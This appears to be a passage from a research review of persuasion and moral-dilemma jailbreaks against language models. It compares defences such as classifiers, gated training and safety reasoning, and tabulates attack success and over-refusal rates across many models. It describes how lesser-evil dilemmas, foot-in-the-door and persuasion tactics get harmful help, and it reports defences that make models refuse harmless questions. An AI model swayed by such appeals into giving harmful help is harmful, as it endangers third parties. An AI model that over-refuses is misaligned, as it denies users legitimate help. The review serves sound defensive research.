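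These tests used prompts written without knowledge of the defence, and a determined attacker would adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates above 95% for an adaptive attack on two prompting-based defences, although these protect against instructions hidden in untrusted text, not against persuasion.

### Checking messages with a classifier

Chua and colleagues tested three existing defences against their dilemma attack. Self Reminder adds text that reminds the model to answer responsibly, and SmoothLLM makes random character changes like those above. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, labels messages and responses as safe or unsafe. The table gives the ASR of the dilemma attack.

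| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Self Reminder | 32% | 72% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 36% | 64% | 52% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 16% | 36% | 20% |

Llama Guard 3 was the most effective defence on every model except GPT-4o. It was less effective against ActorAttack, which approaches the harmful request through a series of related questions. On DeepSeek-V3, it cut the dilemma's success by 60 points and ActorAttack's by 16. One likely reason is that a dilemma has to describe the harmful act to weigh it against the alternative, and the classifier can detect that description. Lesser-evil appeals may therefore be easier to filter than attacks that leave the harmful aim unstated.

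The sample may have contained only 25 requests, which would give each figure a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so only the large differences are reliable.

Chua and colleagues also don't report how many harmless messages Llama Guard 3 blocked. Khorramrouz and colleagues, who tested no defences against their own attack, warn that overly strict filters would refuse more legitimate users. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six guardrails against five jailbreaks on AI agents that act in a physical environment, and found a consistent trade-off between security, usability and efficiency.

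A classifier can also detect the jailbreak technique instead of harmful content. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that labels for harmful content give little warning when a conversation steers a model gradually. They tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector with and without their taxonomy of techniques, which includes persuasion, in its prompt. But honest and dishonest harm-reduction appeals use the same argument, so a detector that flags the argument flags both kinds of user.

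### Training a model to discuss a dilemma without giving instructions

Chua and colleagues also designed a defence that trains a model to answer a harmful dilemma with analysis instead of a refusal. Suppose a user says that a village will lose its clinic unless somebody forges a signature, and asks how to forge it. The trained model can discuss whether saving the clinic would justify the forgery and whom the forgery would wrong, but it shouldn't explain how to copy a signature. It should answer harmless questions as usual.

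Chua and colleagues made the harmful examples by turning requests from published test sets into dilemmas, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the reasoning and model answers for them. The harmless examples came from 1,500 instructions in Alpaca, a general training set.

The method leaves the model's original weights alone. It adds a small set of new weights to layers 16 to 31, and a gate that controls how strongly they act. The gate is a classifier that reads the activations at layer 12 and gives a number g between 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. Each adjusted layer then computes

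output = W(x) + (g + ε) × A(x),

where x is the input to the layer, W(x) is what the original weights produce, A(x) is what the added weights produce, and ε is a small constant that keeps the added weights slightly active at all times. Chua and colleagues trained the gate first and then froze it. If they had trained both parts together, the gate could have learned to stay shut, because that would have avoided any penalty for the changes that the added weights made.

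If g and ε are both zero, the model behaves exactly like the original, so Chua and colleagues argue that safety need not reduce its ability on harmless questions. In their experiments, though, they set ε to 0.01, and a gate can open by mistake.

They compared the method with four others. One prompts the model to reason step by step. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that harmful internal states become incoherent, and RepBend pushes the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests apart. RATIONAL trains the model to write out a safety rationale before it answers.

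The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns of figures are ASRs on StrongREJECT requests. The XSTest, PHTest and FalseReject columns give the share of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito, that the model refused. The MMLU column gives the share of exam questions it answered correctly.

| Version | Dilemma | Logical appeal | XSTest | PHTest | FalseReject | MMLU |
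|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 42% | 61% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 73% | 21% | 9% | 4% | 37% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 13% | 14% | 2% | 58% | 93% | 53% |
| RATIONAL | 3% | 0% | 25% | 77% | 88% | 41% |
| RepBend | 20% | 2% | 9% | 2% | 22% | 62% |
| Gated training | 1% | 0% | 14% | 27% | 60% | 56% |
| Gated training with full conversations | 0% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 19% | 51% |

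Gated training cut the dilemma's success rate from 66% to 1%, but the model refused many more harmless questions. When Chua and colleagues trained the model on full attack conversations, no dilemma succeeded and it refused fewer harmless questions than the original model did, but it lost 10 points on MMLU.

The size of the MMLU loss is uncertain because each benchmark sample contained only 100 questions. A 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the samples are independent, and somewhat less if every version answered the same questions. Chance probably moves these scores by several points, since gated training raised Mistral 7B's MMLU score by seven points and nothing about the method should make a model better at exams. If the loss on Llama is real, the gate must be opening on ordinary exam questions, because the added weights do almost nothing when it is shut. RATIONAL's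 20-point loss is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of over-refusal benchmark also matters. A model with circuit breakers refused 2% of questions on XSTest but 93% on FalseReject, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

These benchmarks may also understate how often gated training causes over-refusal. The paper defines a refusal as an answer that avoids the task, and it identifies refusals by their phrasing. If a user asks how to get rid of mosquitoes and receives an essay on the ethics of killing insects, the essay could count as an answer because it contains no refusal phrase. Gated training teaches a model to write this kind of essay when the gate opens.

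The bigger weakness is that Chua and colleagues trained and tested the defence on the same family of attack, using dilemmas generated by their own method. They name StrongREJECT as the test set in one part of the appendix and list it among the sources of training scenarios in another. If the same requests appeared in both training and testing, an attack success rate of 0% or 1% would partly measure how well the model remembered them.

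Some evidence suggests that the training taught the models to resist more than this one attack. Logical appeal, which wasn't part of the training, fell from 20% to 0% on Llama and from 41% to 0% on Mistral. DRA, the attack that disguises the request, fell from 23% to at most 1% on Llama. But an overlap in requests would weaken this evidence too, since the model might recognise a familiar request even when it is presented differently.

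The gate may miss new attacks. When Chua and colleagues trained similar classifiers at different layers and tested them on unfamiliar attacks, detection scores were 0.62 to 0.77 at layers 20 to 24 but only 0.09 to 0.20 at early layers. They put the gate at layer 12 so that it could act before the model commits to complying, which may make it less accurate.

### Reasoning about safety before answering

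More reasoning might help a model recognise a bad argument, or make it more likely to accept one. Under the step-by-step prompt, the dilemma's success rate rose from 66% to 73% on Llama and fell from 44% to 36% on Mistral. With 100 requests, chance could explain either change.

The prompt included only a general instruction to reason, with no topic specified. RATIONAL trains the model to reason about safety in particular. This cut the dilemma's success rate to 3%, but the model then refused 88% of the harmless questions in FalseReject because it had learned to look for danger in every request.

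Deliberative alignment trains a model to identify the relevant safety rules and reason over them before it answers, which gives its reasoning a fixed standard. A developer could instead put all of its safety rules in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this makes responses slow and that the model may still overlook a rule. Deliberative alignment should suit moral appeals, because a rule can specify which user claims should count and which harms are too grave for any claim to matter. But general studies of reasoning and safety can't show whether a model would apply such a rule correctly to a clever dilemma. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), for instance, does not directly study jailbreaks.

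Chua and colleagues' results for reasoning models suggest that a model can resist dilemmas without refusing harmless questions, so the trade-off in the Llama results isn't inevitable. The dilemma succeeded on Kimi K2 Thinking 6% of the time, and the model refused none of the questions from XSTest or FalseReject. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B refused at most 8% of either set, but the dilemma succeeded on them far more often. The gated Llama in the same comparison refused 60% of the FalseReject questions. Kimi is a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

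### What a defence loses by ignoring reasons

The trained summariser works by discarding the user's reasons, so the target model can't take good reasons into account. Suppose an outreach worker writes that her clients will take street pills whatever she tells them, and asks what dealers mix into the pills so that she can warn people. The summary might ask only what dealers mix into pills, and a model that refuses that question without context will then refuse her too. The summariser's training may make this worse, because every persuasive example in it hid a harmful request. Without comparable examples of honest reasons for asking about a risky subject, the summariser might turn her question into a request for help with adulterating drugs.

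The value of a stated reason depends on how often people lie about it. Suppose 100 people ask the outreach worker's question, 70 of them for a good purpose, and the developer wants the model to answer only if at least 80% of the people who get an answer have a good purpose. A model that ignores reasons has to refuse all 100, including the 70 with a good purpose. Now suppose 42 of the 70 explain their purpose, and six of the other 30 invent a similar one. The model can answer these 48 people, since 42 of them (87.5%) are honest. But if all 30 learn to invent a good purpose, only 42 of the 72 people who state one (58%) are honest, and the model should refuse again.

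This is the best argument for ignoring reasons, and it is most convincing when a single mistake could be catastrophic. Questions about drug safety call for a lower standard because refusing can also do harm. For example, the outreach worker's clients may take the pills without a warning.

Gated training lets the model consider the reason, but the model could still fail to help her. The useful part of a harm-reduction answer is usually a practical detail, and the method trains the model to leave out such details when the gate opens. A discussion of whether it is right to help drug users would be no use to her. She gets a proper answer only if the gate classifies her question as harmless, and the gate was trained to detect harmful requests partly on moral dilemmas.

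MT-bench and MMLU wouldn't measure this loss, because they contain general tasks and exam questions. To measure it, a researcher could collect risky questions that are acceptable to answer because the reason given is true, have experts in harm reduction write good answers, and compare the model's answers with and without the defence.

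## Which models give way most

Chua and colleagues put the same kind of lesser-evil dilemma to eight models. The attack succeeded on 87% of requests to GLM-4-Plus and 14% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacker, requests and judge were the same for both, so most of the gap must come from the models. A gap between two separate studies could also come from differences in the attacker, requests or judge, so it only makes sense to rank models tested in the same experiment.

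Four more studies tested several models each. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 520 harmful requests using each of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion and sent them to six open models. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five conversations between an automated attacker and each of three models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measures how often a single persuasive message worked on three Claude models. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker against each of four small open models and found that different tactics succeeded on different models.

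| Experiment | Models | Gave way most | Gave way least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, up to 120 persuasive prompts | 5 | GPT-4, 88% | Claude 1 and Claude 2, 0% |
| Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, seven persuasive prompts | 6 | Vicuna, 72% | Llama 2, 28% |
| Chua and colleagues, dilemma | 8 | GLM-4-Plus, 87% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14% |
| Chua and colleagues, dilemma, reasoning models | 3 | Qwen3-32B, 46% | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6% |
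| Khorramrouz and colleagues, moral duty, one run | 5 | DeepSeek-V3.1, 96% | GPT-4.1, 66% |
| Feng and colleagues, persuasion over several turns | 4 | Mistral 7B, 95% | Gemma 2 9B, 81% |
| *ADVERSA*, several turns | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2 of 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, 1 of 5 each |
| *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, one persuasive message | 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 7.6% | Claude Fable 5, 0.4% |

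The percentages in different rows aren't comparable. The last row, for example, gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, while the first row counts a request as a success if any of 120 prompts worked. Newer models have also replaced nearly all the models listed, including all those in the first four rows except perhaps Kimi.

### The Claude pattern and its exceptions

Claude models were the most resistant in two of the experiments that also tested other companies' models. In one of these, Zeng and colleagues tried five attacks, including strings of gibberish, and none succeeded on more than 4% of requests to either Claude model. The models' resistance there had little to do with persuasion in particular.

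They suggest reinforcement learning from AI feedback as an explanation, in which a model rather than a person judges another model's answers during training. They did not test this. Claude and the GPT models differ in many other ways, so a test would require training the same model twice, once with feedback from people and once with feedback from a model.

In Chua and colleagues' revised table, six of the nine attacks had their lowest or joint-lowest success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Logical appeal was not one of the six, but its 3% on Claude is too close to the 0% or 1% on four other models to mean much. Claude was average against the other two attacks. ActorAttack succeeded 37% of the time on Claude, compared with 28% on Llama 3.1 and 30% on GPT-4. FITD, named after the foot-in-the-door technique, succeeded 29% of the time on Claude, the same as on GLM-4-Plus and more than twice the 12%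 on Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5.

ActorAttack's 37% on Claude 3.7 is hard to trust, though. In the first version of the study, the best of the seven rival attacks on that model was logical appeal, with 3%. ActorAttack was one of the seven, so the revision raised its rate by at least 34 points. The switch from human labels to a model judge might explain some of the increase but probably not all of it, since ActorAttack's rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 31% to 28% between the same two versions. If the first version is right, Claude resisted every attack in the table except the dilemma, which worked to some extent.

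*ADVERSA* ranks Claude Opus 4.6 as the most vulnerable of three models, with two successful jailbreaks in five conversations. Both came in the first round, and all three judges gave both answers the top score. But with only five conversations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is also unfair to Claude, because Gemini faced fewer attacks after the attacker model refused to write three of its messages. The timing of the successes is more informative than the ranking. All four in the study came in the first two rounds, although conversations could run to ten, so continuing past the second round gained the attacker nothing.

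Claude models can also be the easiest to persuade when the request is mild. In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, the technique significantly increased compliance only in four Claude models. The requests were for negative opinions about institutions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that Claude models resist attacks aimed at dangerous material.

### Rankings that change with the attack and the score

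Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report results for the plain requests on every model, and these show that a single ranking can mean little. They counted a request as a success if at least one of its seven persuasive versions got a harmful answer, but they tried each plain request only once.

The table's column for seven plain attempts gives an upper limit, calculated from the plain rate as if the attempts were independent. The last two columns give the average StrongREJECT score, on a scale from 0 to 1. PAIR, the automated prompt-rewriting attack, ran on the same requests.

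| Model | Plain, one attempt | Plain, seven attempts, at most | Seven persuasive versions | PAIR | Score, plain | Score, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 78% | 72% | 85% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 81% | 66% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 79% | 46% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 14% | 30% | 86% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
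| Llama 2 | 2% | 10% | 28% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Vicuna ranks as the most susceptible model, but on Vicuna, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, seven plain attempts could have done as well as the seven persuasive prompts did. On the other three models, the persuasive prompts beat the most that seven plain attempts could have achieved by 16 to 24 points, so the rewriting must have helped. These three models look least susceptible in the ranking, but they provide the clearest evidence that persuasive wording works.

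The paper's measure of improvement supports the same conclusion, but for a bad reason. It divides the rise in the success rate by the success rate with persuasive prompts, so any model that starts near zero gets a figure near 100%. Phi-4 ranks first with a gain of 97%, although its success rate rose by only 29 points. Vicuna's rose by 52 points, but the paper reports its gain as 73%.

The success rates rely partly on a check for stock refusal phrases, and they don't match the StrongREJECT scores. Llama 3 has a success rate of 46% but an average score of 0.08, about the same as Llama 2's. One in five plain requests to it counted as a success, but the average score was 0.02, so those successes averaged at most about 0.1 and can have contained very little useful help. DeepSeek-R1's average score on plain requests, 0.38, is instead higher than its success rate of 21%, which is possible only if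 the phrase check rejected some answers that scored as useful.

The ranking of the models also changes with the attack. PAIR makes Gemma 3 the most vulnerable, at 86%, and Llama 3 the least, at 40%. The relative strength of the principles of influence also varies by model. Authority was the strongest principle on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and the weakest on Llama 3, while reciprocity was the weakest on the five models other than Llama 3. Similarly, Khorramrouz and colleagues found that the morally restated request in their system had more effect than the account of past cases on GPT-4.1 and Phi-4, and less on the other three models.

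A model's ranking as the safest in one of these studies therefore applies only to one attack and one scoring rule. Even a large lead can disappear under a different attack. Gemma 3 was 41 points behind Vicuna under the seven principles but one point ahead under PAIR.

### Whether capable models are easier to persuade

Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models may be more vulnerable to persuasion than weaker ones, if the model family is susceptible at all. They reasoned that a more capable and helpful model understands a persuasive message better and so responds to it more. Later papers often leave out the condition about model families. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), for example, cites the study for the claim that stronger models can be more susceptible.

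The original evidence for a difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was thin. Zeng and colleagues plot a higher success rate against GPT-4 after one pass through the persuasion techniques. After three passes, persuasion had worked on 44 of 50 requests to GPT-4 and 43 of 50 to GPT-3.5. After ten, it had worked on 46 for GPT-4 and 47 for GPT-3.5.

The scoring may have made stronger models look more likely to give way, because only answers with the top mark for harmfulness counted as successes. A stronger model writes fuller answers, so it could reach the top mark more often without agreeing to help more often. The attacker introduced a bias in the other direction, because Zeng and colleagues had trained it on prompts that worked against GPT-3.5.

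Their defence tests provide better evidence. When a system prompt told the models to resist persuasion, the attack still succeeded on 38% of requests to GPT-4 but only 12% of those to GPT-3.5. The gap is about three times its standard error. It might mean that GPT-4 is easier to persuade, or that GPT-3.5 applied the instruction more bluntly.

Chua and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in order of release, so their table is the best place to look for a trend within one model family.

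| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Dilemma | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| FITD | 12% | 26% | 38% |
| ActorAttack | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| Jigsaw | 43% | 42% | 5% |

GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable of the three to seven of the nine attacks, including the one that uses a persuasion technique from Zeng and colleagues' list. The success rate rose with each model only for the dilemma and FITD. Both attacks get the model to agree to something early and then build on it. A more capable model might keep better track of what it has already agreed to, but nobody has tested that explanation. The rise for the dilemma also depends on the version of the study, since the first version had success rates of 43% for GPT-3.5 and 36% for GPT-4.

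Three other experiments tested both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o gave way less in each. Cialdini's principles raised its compliance less, and it gave up fewer correct answers under repeated pressure (12.5% versus 24.4% on safety questions) and after a misleading note about what others thought (13.1% versus 68.2% on moral questions). Giving up a correct answer isn't the same as giving harmful help, but these results contradict the idea that understanding an argument better makes a model yield to it more.

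Persuasion raised the success rate by 26 points on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, another pair from one family. The newer Llama 3 had a higher success rate under persuasion, 46% compared with 28% for Llama 2. That seems to support the claim, but Llama 3 also complied more often with plain requests.

*Can Persuasion Break AI Safety*, a blog post about one person's experiment with 100 harmful prompts, reports that the prompts' success rate on GPT-4 fell from 33% to 21% when they were rewritten in a persuasive style, while the rate on GPT-3.5 rose. The standard error of the GPT-4 change is about 6 points, so the fall could be chance.

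GPT-4.1 was the least vulnerable of the five models in Khorramrouz and colleagues' study, which included the much smaller Phi-4, so it also looks like a counterexample. But that ranking comes from answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. When the models are ranked by how completely their own replies to the restated requests met the original request, Phi-4 gave the least help and GPT-4.1 came third. The study has only one model from each company, so it can't test a claim about models within a family, but it does count against the broader version that later papers repeat.

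*IndicSafeEval* (2026) offers the best support for the mechanism Zeng and colleagues proposed. It tested persuasive jailbreaks on open models in several Indian languages. The models gave way more often in languages they handle fluently, such as English and Hindi. The paper attributes many of the low success rates in other languages to poor command of those languages rather than better safety training. These results compare the same model at different levels of ability, which a comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cannot do.

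This evidence supports the modest claim that a model has to understand an argument before the argument can work. Even this is complicated, because a model with a poor command of a language may be willing to help but produce an answer too garbled for the judge to count as compliance.

Reasoning is one kind of capability, and Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, one of which has extra training in reasoning. They place models on a common scale using the formula

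P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's resistance and β is the difficulty of the request. A request with a higher β is harder to refuse, usually because it comes with a device such as role play. Wang and colleagues first estimated β for each request from the responses of nine open models, then used the same requests to estimate θ for five others.

Extra reasoning made Phi-4 much harder to talk out of a correct answer and slightly easier to get harmful help from. The ordinary version had a resistance to harmful requests of 2.19 and the reasoning version 1.78. On a request that the ordinary version refuses 90% of the time, the reasoning version would refuse about 86% of the time. On a separate scale for keeping a correct answer under pressure, the reasoning version scored 3.13 and the ordinary version 1.35. Where the ordinary version keeps its answer half the time, the reasoning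 version would do so about 85% of the time. The harmful requests used many kinds of jailbreak, so the small loss of resistance may have nothing to do with moral arguments.

Size didn't predict resistance among the five models either. Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the two smallest, was the most resistant, with a score of 3.60. It also refused harmless requests more than any of the others, so its high score may only mean that it tends to refuse anything that looks suspicious. Success rates alone can't distinguish such a model from one that judges requests well.

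### Persuasion against models from 2026

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports the most recent separate figures for persuasion, which succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. Each attempt was a single message, with no revision after a refusal, and counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful.

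The study's attack success rates are per attempt. With ten independent attempts per request, at least one would succeed on at most about 55% of requests to Fable 5.1, 26% to Opus 4.8 and 4% to Fable 5. The prompts and judges have changed since Claude 2 scored 0% in 2024, so the 3.00% doesn't mean that Claude has become easier to persuade.

On the same test, Fable 5.1 gave way about 18 times as often as the earlier Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive message scored less than a point below a tree search, which tries many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. On the other two models, attacks that adapt to the replies did best.

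Attacks that only disguise the text of a request rarely worked on the two models for which the study gives counts. In roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Persuasion and the adaptive attacks accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5.

The study's figures are for persuasion in general, so they don't show how well harm-reduction or lesser-evil appeals work. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than every model in these experiments. Neither their developers nor outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute appear to have published a separate jailbreak rate for persuasive or moral framings on any of the three. The rankings of older models are a poor guide to these three, given how much changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.
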